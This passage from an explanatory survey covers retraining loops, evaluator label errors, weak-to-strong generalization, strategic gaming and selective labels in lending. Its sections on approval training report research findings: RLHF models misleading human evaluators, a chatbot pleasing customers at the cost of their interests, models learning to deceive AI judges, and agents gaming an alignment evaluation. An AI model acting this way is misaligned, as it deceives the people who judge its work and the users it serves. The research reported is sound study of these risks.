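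An abrupt response removes that protection. Take a group that defaults 10% of the time if it gets the lender's low rate, which requires a score below 0.2, and 55% of the time otherwise. (The numbers are exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple.)

1. With correct labels, a lender starting from data on low-rate loans gives the group a score of 0.10. It keeps the low rate and goes on defaulting 10% of the time.
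2. With flips at rate 0.2, the first refit gives a score of 0.26. The lender still accepts the group, as it should, but no longer at the low rate.
3. The group now defaults 55% of the time, and the next refit gives 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.53. The lender rejects it.

If the lender still learns the outcomes of rejected applicants, the score stays at 0.53. Each decision was correct for the population the lender had at the time, and the label flips were equal and random throughout. Yet the group ends up rejected, when with correct labels it would have kept its cheap loans.

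### Errors that the model cannot represent

The geometry of least squares provides a good argument that a model trained on an evaluator's labels need not eventually copy the evaluator's mistakes.

Suppose a loan officer rates each applicant's risk of default in percentage points, and the lender fits a model to the ratings. Let f be the true risk and e the officer's error, both functions of the applicant's features, so that the ratings are f + e. The models available to the lender form a linear class, such as all weighted sums of certain features. The least-squares fit is the member of the class closest to the ratings, which is their projection P onto the class:

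fit = P(f + e) = Pf + Pe.

The label error e changes the fitted model by Pe, the projection of e onto the model class. The remainder, e − Pe, is orthogonal to every function in the class and has no effect on the fit.

For example, let u be +1 for low income and −1 for high income, and let v be +1 for one neighbourhood and −1 for another, with all four combinations equally common. True risk depends only on income. The officer exaggerates the effect of income and is prejudiced against one neighbourhood, so the officer's error is e = 3u + 4v, and its mean square is 9 + 16 = 25. A model that uses only income can't represent the prejudice, so its error is only 3u. Its mean squared error is therefore 9, lower than that of the officer who supplied all of its labels.

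Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version. If the model class is convex and contains the target, the model's squared error is at most the evaluator's squared error minus the misfit. The misfit is the mean squared difference between the model's outputs and the labels it was trained on. In the example, the evaluator's squared error is 25 and the misfit is 16, so the bound is 9. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The theorem is attractive in practice because an owner can measure the misfit without any correct labels. But it requires the class to contain the target, or nearly so, and the owner can't check that from the evaluator's labels.

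When the class doesn't contain the target, the model's error also includes the part of the target it can't represent. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that for a linear class the model's error is ‖f − Pf‖² + ‖Pe‖², where f is the target, e is the evaluator's error and P is the projection onto the class. The model therefore beats the evaluator only if the part of the evaluator's error that the projection removes is larger than the part of the target that the class misses. They compare two cases in which the evaluator's average squared error is 5. The model's error is 3 if the larger part of the evaluator's error lies outside the class, but 6, worse than the evaluator's, if it lies inside. They also construct two worlds with identical inputs and evaluator labels. Training on those labels lowers the error by 3 in one world and raises it by 1 in the other, and no method can distinguish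 the two worlds without some correct labels.

The projection doesn't undo the compression caused by random flips, just as a larger sample didn't undo it for the coin. When both labels flip at the same rate ρ, the average error is ρ(1 − 2η(x)). Any linear class that contains η and a constant also contains this error, so the fitted model includes all of it.

A retraining loop adds a further difficulty, because what the projection discards depends on the population. Suppose the applicant pool changes in response to the scores until low income and living in the disfavoured neighbourhood have a correlation of 0.5, with each category as common as before. Because income now partly predicts neighbourhood, the best income-only fit to the officer's prejudice, 4v, is 2u instead of zero, and the model's inherited error grows from 3u to 5u. Its squared error rises from 9 to 25, even though the officer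 has not changed and the model still ignores neighbourhood.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

For language models, the evidence that a model can outperform its evaluator began with Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels alone. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

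(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model after training on correct labels. In one image-classification test, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student recovered 41.5% of the gap.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from near zero with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were close in size. In predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, it was usually around 10%. An extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the models differed most in size,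 but it helped little or did harm on some tasks.

One of their smaller experiments tests the projection argument almost directly. They trained simple classifiers on features taken from a language model, using sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of errors. When the labels came from a classifier that used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the mistakes and did little better than its supervisor. When the mistakes were random flips, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. When both kinds were mixed, the student removed the random errors and ended up close to the classifier that had produced the labels.

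Later replications have been less uniform. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) applied the idea to pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text, and found that smaller teachers made students more accurate on later tasks and better at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text. But a student with 8 billion parameters became worse at predicting text like its training data with every smaller teacher. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods on small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of AI agents then raised this to 97% after 800 cumulative hours of work. This progress was on one benchmark, and Anthropic reported that the agents had also gamed the evaluation in unexpected ways. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in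 production.

### When the model can represent the errors too

The reply weakens as the model becomes able to represent the evaluator's mistakes. If the lender in the example adds neighbourhood to the model, the model class contains all of e, and the model's squared error rises from 9 to 25. The extra feature lets the model learn the prejudice in the officer's ratings, though it would have done no harm with correct labels.

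Burns and colleagues found that larger student language models agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did. A large model can presumably express those errors, but with limited fine-tuning it tends to find the intended task first. The researchers warn that this result may not carry over to human supervisors. Their students had little experience of imitating small models, whereas a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may already be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

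The amount of training also matters. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain fitting should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. In their preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often peaked and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

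Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how this can happen even when student and teacher are the same kind of linear model. A student fitted to m teacher-labelled cases can only express combinations of those cases, so a small sample restricts it much as a small model class would. The student beats the teacher only at intermediate values of m, because it misses the signal with too few cases and inherits the teacher's noise with too many. They note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) had already observed this in language models, where adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage despite a large capacity gap.

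In other theoretical work too, the outcome depends on the kind of error. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which only the last layer is trained. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold, but they also identify conditions with no improvement. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but that its performance is limited by what the teacher cannot detect. For reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, likewise find that some models learn the task while others fit the noise.

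Retraining loops tend to push the model towards imitating the evaluator. An owner who refits on all past data, which earlier sections described as a way to stabilize the loop, has more of the same evaluator's labels every round. If the model is flexible, these extra labels gradually weaken the restriction that kept the evaluator's mistakes out. Using only a small sample each round would preserve that restriction but bring back sampling error. Kabra and Patel found that further rounds do not remove this error.

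## Evaluator errors that those being scored can exploit

The loan officer in the previous section was prejudiced about neighbourhoods, which applicants can't easily change. But evaluators may also respond to features that people can change quickly, such as the layout of a CV or the confident tone of an essay. Once a model rewards such a feature, people produce more of it. Retraining is a good defence against this when the labels are accurate, and several theorems explain why, but when the labels come from an evaluator who likes the feature, retraining keeps the reward in place.

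### Why gaming fails when the labels are true

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a university whose old records contain two predictors of success: applicants' school grades and the make of car they arrive in on the visit day. Good grades help to cause success, but the car is only a sign of other advantages. If the university rewards grades, applicants study harder and do better at university, so the new data support the weight on grades. If it rewards cars, applicants rent expensive ones, which does nothing for their results. Cars then predict success less well in the next cohort, and the refit gives them less weight.

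How far the weight falls depends on the model's other inputs. Suppose an unobserved advantage h, with variance 1, fully determines success, and the value of the car equals h until people start renting. Renting then adds an amount that varies between families, is unrelated to h, and has a standard deviation equal to θ, the weight the university puts on cars. The best weight for the next cohort is 1/(1 + θ²). Starting from a weight of 1, the refits give 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and they settle at 0.68. The weight doesn't reach zero because people rent fewer cars when the university gives cars less weight, which makes cars informative again. If the university could also observe h, the first few rented cars would bring the weight on cars to zero.

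Bechavod and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. The true outcome is a weighted sum of a person's features, plus noise. A feature is "meaningful" if its true weight isn't zero. Each person sees the current model and uses a limited budget to change whichever feature raises their score most per unit of budget. After each batch of n people, the learner refits by least squares to everyone seen so far. For features that people have modified, the estimated weights approach the true ones, with an error of order √τ/n after τ people.

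A learner's weights on features that nobody modifies can stay wrong indefinitely. Bechavod and colleagues give an example in which the true weights are 1 and 2, but everyone modifies only the first feature, and a learner who breaks ties in favour of small weights keeps publishing 1 and 0. They solve this with a tie-breaking rule that puts a large weight on combinations of features the data haven't yet tested. This gives people a reason to modify new features, and after enough batches the learner recovers every weight.

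Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, allow for features the decision-maker can't see. Their example is a car insurer who notices that minivan owners have few accidents, perhaps because many are careful parents. A driver who buys a minivan for the discount doesn't become more careful. In each round the insurer publishes a pricing rule, a new group of drivers adapts to it, and the insurer observes their visible features and actual accident costs. By testing one direction at a time, an insurer with d visible features can find a rule in d + 1 rounds that nearly maximizes the improvement in drivers' outcomes. The insurer doesn't need to know what the hidden features are or what actions drivers can take. Recovering the true weights is harder, and their method for doing so requires every feature to be visible.

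Shavit and colleagues also split prediction error into the error on the population before gaming and the error in predicting how gaming changes outcomes. Plain refitting doesn't necessarily find the best balance between the two. They cite a proof by Frankel and Kartik that a decision-maker can improve on the fixed points of retraining by committing to use less of the available information. In the car example, a fixed weight of 0.59 has a squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.32 at the stable weight of 0.68.

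The difference between gaming and improvement is causal. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement as a response that raises the true label, and gaming as a response that changes the prediction without changing the true label. The paper proves that any method for designing classifiers that encourage improvement could also find the direction of causation between each linked pair of variables, using one design problem per link. Observational data generally can't determine those directions. Shavit and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they use each published rule as an experiment and learn from the outcomes that follow.

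These results all depend on the true outcome after people have responded. Bechavod's learner receives a noisy but unbiased version of it for every person, and Shavit's insurer receives it in every round. Miller and colleagues give the designer the joint distribution of features and true labels, and their definition compares the true label before and after the response. The usual assumption that gaming leaves outcomes unchanged is even stronger, and *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) aims to relax it.

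If the learner has an evaluator's labels instead, the theorems still hold, but for a different target. Suppose the true weights are β* and the evaluator's error is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights b. Bechavod's learner then recovers the recorded label's weights, β* + b, so it treats a feature as meaningful even if it affects only the evaluator's label and not the true outcome. When people try to exploit that feature, they add variation that helps the learner estimate the evaluator's error precisely. The insurer's experiments would likewise find the rule that most improves recorded outcomes.

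### When the evaluator likes the same feature

A small example shows what happens in the loop. Each person has a quality q, which is the target, and a display feature g, such as the polish of a CV. The model sees both and predicts θ_q·q + θ_g·g. People can't change q, but they respond to the model by setting

g = κθ_g + v,

where κ is the strength of their response and v is individual variation with mean zero and variance s², unrelated to q. The evaluator judges quality correctly but adds b for each unit of display, so the recorded label is q + bg.

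With true labels, the best fit is θ_q = 1 and θ_g = 0, however people have responded. With recorded labels, the weights 1 and b reproduce every label exactly. This is true for any distribution of g, so the first refit arrives at these weights and every later refit returns them. The model's measured error is zero. Its true error for each person is bg, and since g now has mean κb and variance s², its true mean squared error is

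b²(κ²b² + s²).

The table uses b = 0.5, κ = 2 and s² = 0.1, and starts from a model that happens to be perfect.

| Stage | Weight on g | Average g | Squared error on recorded labels | Squared error on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first refit | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| After the refit, before people respond | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| After people respond | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.275 |
| After any further refits | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.275 |

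The first refit makes a perfect model worse, and people's response then makes the true error 11 times larger. To the owner, however, the refit appears to permanently remove a small error. An audit with true labels would miss most of the damage if it used cases collected before people had time to respond.

Convergence does not help detect the problem. The loop converges after one refit whether people respond weakly or strongly, but the size of the error depends heavily on κ. With κ = 10, the true squared error is 6.275. The contraction theorem does not guarantee convergence in this case, because the sensitivity of the distribution map is at least κ, but the loop still converges because the relationship between the features and the recorded labels never changes. An owner who sees quick convergence in a highly responsive population might take it as evidence that the model is robust to gaming.

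Most of the error in the example would do little harm to an owner who only ranks people, because 0.25 of the 0.275 comes from everyone raising g by the same amount, which adds 0.5 to every score. People would still have wasted effort on display. The ranking suffers more if some people are better at display than others. If half of them have κ = 4 and the rest have κ = 0, the first group gains a full point, and on average its members outrank people whose quality is up to one unit higher. The true squared error is then 0.525.

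The owner could also leave g out of the model. A model that sees only q would not pick up the evaluator's preference for display, because g is unrelated to q and the projection argument in the previous section applies. But g predicts the recorded labels very well, so the owner would need a reason other than predictive accuracy to drop it. Quality is also rarely available as a separate variable. A model that grades essays, for example, has to infer quality from the same text that carries the confident tone. Checking some of the labels would lower the weight on g, by an amount derived in a later section.

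### Updating an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes the idea that repeated correction can keep a proxy close to its target. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an AI system's objective. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. In the paper's example, the owner of a recommendation platform cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100.

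If the objective never changes, the system keeps moving resources away from the attributes the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions this eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off, whichever attributes the objective includes. Roughly, the conditions are that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall very low.

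They then let the person look at the world at regular intervals and either set a new objective or switch the system off. This isn't enough by itself. A wasteful system might destroy a large amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The useful result therefore assumes an efficient system, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the named ones. It also uses a quantity called sensitivity, the utility gained from putting one more unit of resources into an attribute:

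sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

where s_i is the level of the attribute, U is the person's utility and C measures resource use.

If the person names the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small efficient changes that raise the proxy also raise true utility, because resources move from less valuable uses to more valuable ones. The person then repeats the procedure from the new state. Each interval brings an improvement as long as the system changes the world slowly enough compared with the time between updates. The guarantee ends when the named attributes no longer have higher sensitivities than every omitted attribute. Convergence to the best possible state also requires the assumption that the system can hold every omitted attribute constant.

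The proof requires the person to see the entire state at every update, including attributes that the current objective leaves out, and to know how much one more unit of each would be worth. For the platform, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2s_i), so the owner has to know the current level of community well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe well-being as extremely challenging to measure, which is why the platform's designers left it out of the proxy.

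Misreading one value can make an update lower total utility instead of raising it. Suppose ad revenue stands at 7, engagement and diversity at 5 each, and well-being at 1. Well-being has a sensitivity of 0.5, engagement and diversity 0.1 each, and ad revenue about 0.07. A correct update would put well-being first. But if a survey overstates well-being as 7, its sensitivity appears to be only 0.07, and the owner puts engagement and diversity first. An efficient system may then take resources from well-being. The owner expects each small unit of well-being given up to yield 1.4 units of engagement, but it yields only 0.2, and total utility falls. An owner who knew the exact resource limit could notice that the four readings exceed it, but few real owners can make that check.

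The theorem supports repeated correction when the owner can measure what the proxy leaves out, but not when those being scored can change the measurements by how they present themselves.

### Approval and correctness in language models

Language models offer a direct test of these ideas because developers train them on approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model produces answers, a person or a model of people's ratings scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The model being trained is in the same position as the people who polished their CVs, but it adapts through training and needs no intention to deceive.

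*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. People had three to ten minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long stories or solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model more convincing without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

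A later ICLR blog post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the size of these effects. They found that the automated judge supplying the reward never saw the story, and that the model saw only a fragment, which was too short to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the judge's approval rose too. They corrected only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they still regard the general risk as real.

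In the display example, a judge without the story can't observe q and can reward only g. With the story it can reward both, so being right becomes an easier way to earn approval. A preference for persuasive answers then does much less damage, because the judge can also check them. The re-examination therefore fits the theory fairly well.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case in which evaluators rate advice before they can check it. A shopping chatbot knew the products' features, but the customer had to rely on its advice. Customers, simulated by a larger language model, rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation, before discovering whether the purchase suited them. The researchers measured true utility separately: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked what the customer needed, and otherwise a positive score that was higher for a cheaper choice. As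 training on the ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell below zero, so by the end the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. Training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

Replacing a judge with a more capable one may only change which errors a model can exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated one large model's scores as the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Some judges gave a score at once, and others reasoned in writing first. Models trained against the first kind got rising scores from their own judge while their scores from the large model began to fall. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with the large model too, but when the researchers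 read the outputs, they found that these models had learned to deceive judges in general. One model with 8 billion parameters beat a much stronger competitor about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a different model that had played no part in its training.

An owner who audits one evaluator with another may miss a weakness that both share. The large model's scores were supposed to stand in for true labels, but they shared a weakness with the judges used in training. Liu and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model on a fixed set of answers. Agreement on those answers poorly predicted what happened once a model had adapted to the judge.

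Training on flawed approval doesn't always make a model worse. In one experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model that already tended to be sycophantic, agreeing with people when it shouldn't, trained on a reward that didn't penalize this. Its false positive rate went from 47.4% to 47.9%, and its accuracy from 52.6% to 51.5%. These changes are well within the variation between runs, so approval training left the existing fault in place without noticeably adding to it.

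*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which errors a model picks up. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point. After training with a lenient AI judge, one model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

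When the lenient judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorized that answer for that question, but the error mostly didn't spread to other questions. The researchers also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for a model to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance. This resembles the earlier finding that random label errors tend to average out.

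Errors that followed a pattern spread to new questions. When a strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind, all of which it had answered correctly before training. It hadn't forgotten the answers, since it got 94% of the questions it had refused right when "I don't know" was blocked. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't show the loss. The judges' models refused about as many questions they could have answered as models trained with equally strict random rejections did, but they refused different kinds of question.

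The form of the answer was the closest match to the display feature. When the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The model can lengthen any answer, whether or not it knows the correct one, so a preference for length is much easier to exploit than a mistake about one fact.

### When fooled evaluators find out

Evaluators can find out later that they were fooled. A customer discovers that the television lacks the promised feature, and a recruiter sees how the person with the polished CV does the job. If evaluators learn from such experiences, b falls, and the model improves when it is retrained. In the display example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the true squared error from 0.275 to 0.022, because people also put less effort into display when the model rewards it less.

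There is some evidence that people can learn in this way. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged which of two texts was written by an AI. Those who were told the answer after each judgement were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who weren't. Several participants without feedback were consistently wrong, apparently because they had settled on a mistaken rule, but nobody in the feedback group showed this pattern. The improvement was modest, even though the feedback was immediate and always correct. Most evaluators get slower and patchier feedback, and the people they score may switch to a new form of display in the meantime.

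Liang and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, which was to show the simulated customers what happened after the purchase before asking for a rating. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and true utility. The outcomes were also simulated, but the researchers argue that they needn't be accurate as long as their errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because the chatbot then can't gain by influencing them. Similarly, in the display example, if the label is q plus an error unrelated to g, the best weight on g is zero even if the error is large, although the owner may need many more cases to estimate that weight precisely.

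A delayed outcome can therefore serve as a true label even if it is imprecise. The owner must attach it to the original case and use it in place of the evaluator's first impression. It must also measure the target and be unaffected by the display. A manager's rating after a year on the job doesn't qualify if the manager values polish as much as the recruiter did.

The outcome also has to arrive in time. Shavit and colleagues note that their methods are best suited to outcomes with short delays, such as short-term creditworthiness, and less suited to those like long-term professional success. If the outcome takes five years and the owner retrains the model every month, it will have been retrained about 60 times on initial judgments before the first correction arrives.

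Loan repayment meets these conditions better than most outcomes. Whether a borrower repays doesn't depend on how well the application was written, and the lender finds out within months or a few years, though only for the applicants it lent to.

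## Labels observed only for accepted cases

A lender's repayment records can be accurate and still omit all the applicants the lender turned down. Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In their main example, a judge must grant a defendant bail before the court can learn whether the defendant will miss a hearing. Similarly, a hospital has test results only for the patients its doctors chose to test.

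The contraction theorem assumes that each refit uses the whole induced distribution D(θ). With selective labels, the model's owner, such as a lender, typically sees everyone's features but only accepted people's outcomes. If the lender accepted people based only on features in its data, accepted and rejected applicants with the same features have the same chance of default. A flexible model can learn correct probabilities for the kinds of people the lender has accepted, but it has to extrapolate to the rest. If the decision also used unrecorded information, even the probabilities the model can learn may be wrong for rejected applicants. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who notices that a patient is in pain and orders a test. An untested patient with the same medical record is probably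 at lower risk.

Missing outcomes also make a model hard to evaluate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the system was stricter than the loan officers, its decisions were easy to check because the loans had been made. Where it was more lenient, there was no loan and so no repayment to check. The resulting error can be large. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated 500 rounds of accepting applicants and retraining on their outcomes. When they evaluated the model on previously accepted applicants, they estimated that about 1.4% of the loans it would approve would go bad, compared with about 21% on a representative sample of applicants.

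### A loop that never sees nine applicants in ten

Valdrighi and colleagues extend performative prediction by specifying which labels the lender observes. In each round the lender deploys θ, the population responds, and the lender sees every applicant's features x. It accepts those whose score f_θ(x) is at least a threshold τ, and learns the outcome y only for accepted applicants. The model therefore also determines which labels are available for the next refit.

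They show how badly this can go with an example in which the population never reacts to the model. In lending terms, 90% of applicants have x = −1, the other 10% have x = +1, and all of them would repay (y = 1). The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the lender accepts anyone for whom θx is at least 0. Raising θ improves the prediction for applicants with x = +1 and worsens it for those with x = −1. With everyone's labels, the best fit is θ = 0, so the model gives every applicant a repayment probability of one half and the lender accepts them all.

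Now suppose the lender starts with θ slightly above zero. It accepts only applicants with x = +1, and they all repay. The loss on their data falls as θ rises, so the refit returns B, the upper end of the range, as does every later refit. The lender keeps rejecting the other 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. If B is 5, the average loss is 0.007 on the accepted applicants and 4.5 on the whole population.

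The true distribution map has zero sensitivity here, but the accepted data change abruptly. At θ = 0 they include every applicant, and at any higher value they include only a tenth of applicants. The earlier displacement bound is of little use because the accepted and full populations are so far apart.

The example is extreme partly because the model has no intercept. With one, it could predict that both types repay. But the lender would still have no outcomes for applicants with x = −1, so its prediction for them would depend on how the fitting method extrapolates.

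### Preparing for the worst among rejected applicants

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose uses the features of rejected applicants and limits on what their labels could be.

1. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) on α(x), the probability of a positive label. Limits of 0 and 1 are always valid.
2. Let Δ be the loss if y = 1 minus the loss if y = 0. The expected loss is then ℓ(x, 0; θ) + α(x)Δ. This is a straight line in α(x), so its highest value is at one of the two limits. The lender uses a smooth function that is always at least as high:

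   ℓ(x, 0; θ) + log(e^(l(x)Δ) + e^(u(x)Δ)).

3. The next model minimizes the ordinary loss on accepted applicants plus this worst-case loss on rejected ones. The lender deploys it and repeats the process, which the paper calls robust RRM.

The worst-case loss is still γ-strongly convex, but it may not be jointly smooth, because the limits can jump between one applicant and a very similar one. The contraction theorem therefore doesn't apply, and Valdrighi and colleagues do not prove that robust RRM converges. They guarantee the bound given earlier, which says that robust RRM stays within κ/(1 − εβ/γ) of the true stable point in the long run. For logistic regression, the one-round gap κ is at most R/γ times the average width of the limits, where R is the largest possible size of a feature vector and accepted applicants count as having zero width. The lender can reduce the bound by accepting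 more people or narrowing the limits.

To narrow the limits on a rejected applicant's probability of repayment, the lender needs to know how quickly that probability can change between similar applicants. Let L_x be the most it can change per unit of distance in x. If accepted applicants at one value of x repay with probability 0.6 and L_x is 0.15, a rejected applicant two units away must have a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The lender calculates this range from each group of accepted applicants, then uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

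Applying this method to the two-point example, with B = 5 and a lender that starts above zero, gives the following results.

| Labels used for refitting | Final θ | Predicted repayment at x = −1 | Share accepted | Loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Accepted applicants' only | 5 | 0.007 | 10% | 4.51 |
| Accepted, with limits of 0 and 1 for the rest | 0.105 | 0.474 | 10% | 0.74 |
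| Accepted, with limits of 0.7 and 1 for the rest | 0 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.69 |

Even the uninformative limits bring θ most of the way back to the true stable point, because they pull the predictions for rejected applicants towards one half. But the lender still rejects the same 90% of applicants. A model can be close to the true stable point and still make very different decisions if many applicants are near the threshold. The limits of 0.7 and 1, which follow from L_x = 0.15, also correct the decisions.

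### The lending experiment

Valdrighi and colleagues tested robust RRM on simulated loans over 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. They based credit scores and repayment rates on data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. After each deployment, scores rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the others, by an amount that grew with the model's prediction. The training objective also penalized differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants.

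Their reference point was ordinary RRM with everyone's labels. Robust RRM ended at an average distance of 0.212 from its stable point, closer than any of the four other methods:

- Training on accepted applicants only.
- Pooling accepted applicants from the last three rounds, an adaptation of the averaging method of Khorsandi and colleagues. It did almost exactly as well as using the latest round alone, so having more old data didn't make up for the missing labels.
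- Filling in missing labels with the model's own predictions and refitting until they stabilize.
- A "doubly robust" estimator, which combines predicted labels with weights based on each applicant's chance of acceptance. It diverged, possibly because it requires every applicant to have some chance, and a fixed threshold gives many of them none.

These results assume that the lender knows L_x, which was 0.15 in the simulation. The final distance rose to 0.282 when the researchers set L_x 50% too high and fell to 0.159 when they set it 50% too low. The smaller constant narrows the limits, which apparently still contained the true probabilities for most applicants. But nothing ensures this, so the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. The loss on the full population was 0.336 in all these cases, which suggests that the differences in distance mattered little here.

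A real lender couldn't use this finding to choose a smaller constant, since measuring the distance requires the missing labels. Valdrighi and colleagues also acknowledge that L_x can't be determined from accepted cases alone, because two repayment curves may agree for everyone the lender accepts and differ sharply for those it rejects. They suggest using expert knowledge or a random sample of applicants. An estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants was 0.287, nearly double the true value. Using it raised the distance to 0.363 but increased the loss by only 0.001.

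Other outside information can limit what the missing labels might be. Balachandar and colleagues studied breast cancer among 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed. Without further information, the rate among the untested women could be anything. Public statistics, however, put the overall rate at about 2%, which implies roughly 1% among the untested. This average doesn't show which women are at risk, so the researchers combine it with assumptions about how doctors decide whom to test.

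### When a rejection becomes a label

Many organizations fill in the missing label. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that medical datasets often record untested patients as not having the disease. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's labels will be wrong.

In lending and fraud detection, practitioners usually make the opposite assumption. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studies applications to open accounts at a large bank. When the fraud model flags an application, the bank blocks it and never learns whether it was fraudulent. Even so, practitioners commonly use blocked applications as examples of fraud when training the next model.

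When fraud is rare, recording every flagged application as fraud can make most of the fraud labels wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and that the model flags 60 of these along with 5% of the 9,900 honest ones. The bank records all 555 flagged applications as fraud and later discovers the 40 it missed. Its files now contain 595 applications labeled as fraud, of which 495 are honest.

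The false positive rate, the share of honest applicants whom the model flags, then becomes misleading. Measured on these records, it is zero, because every honest applicant the model flagged counts as a fraudster. Suppose the bank allows each new model a measured rate of 5%, and each new model repeats all the earlier flags. It can then flag another 5% of the applicants still recorded as honest. Over four models, the true rate would rise from 5% to 9.8%, 14.3% and 18.5%, while the measured rate would be 5% for each new model.

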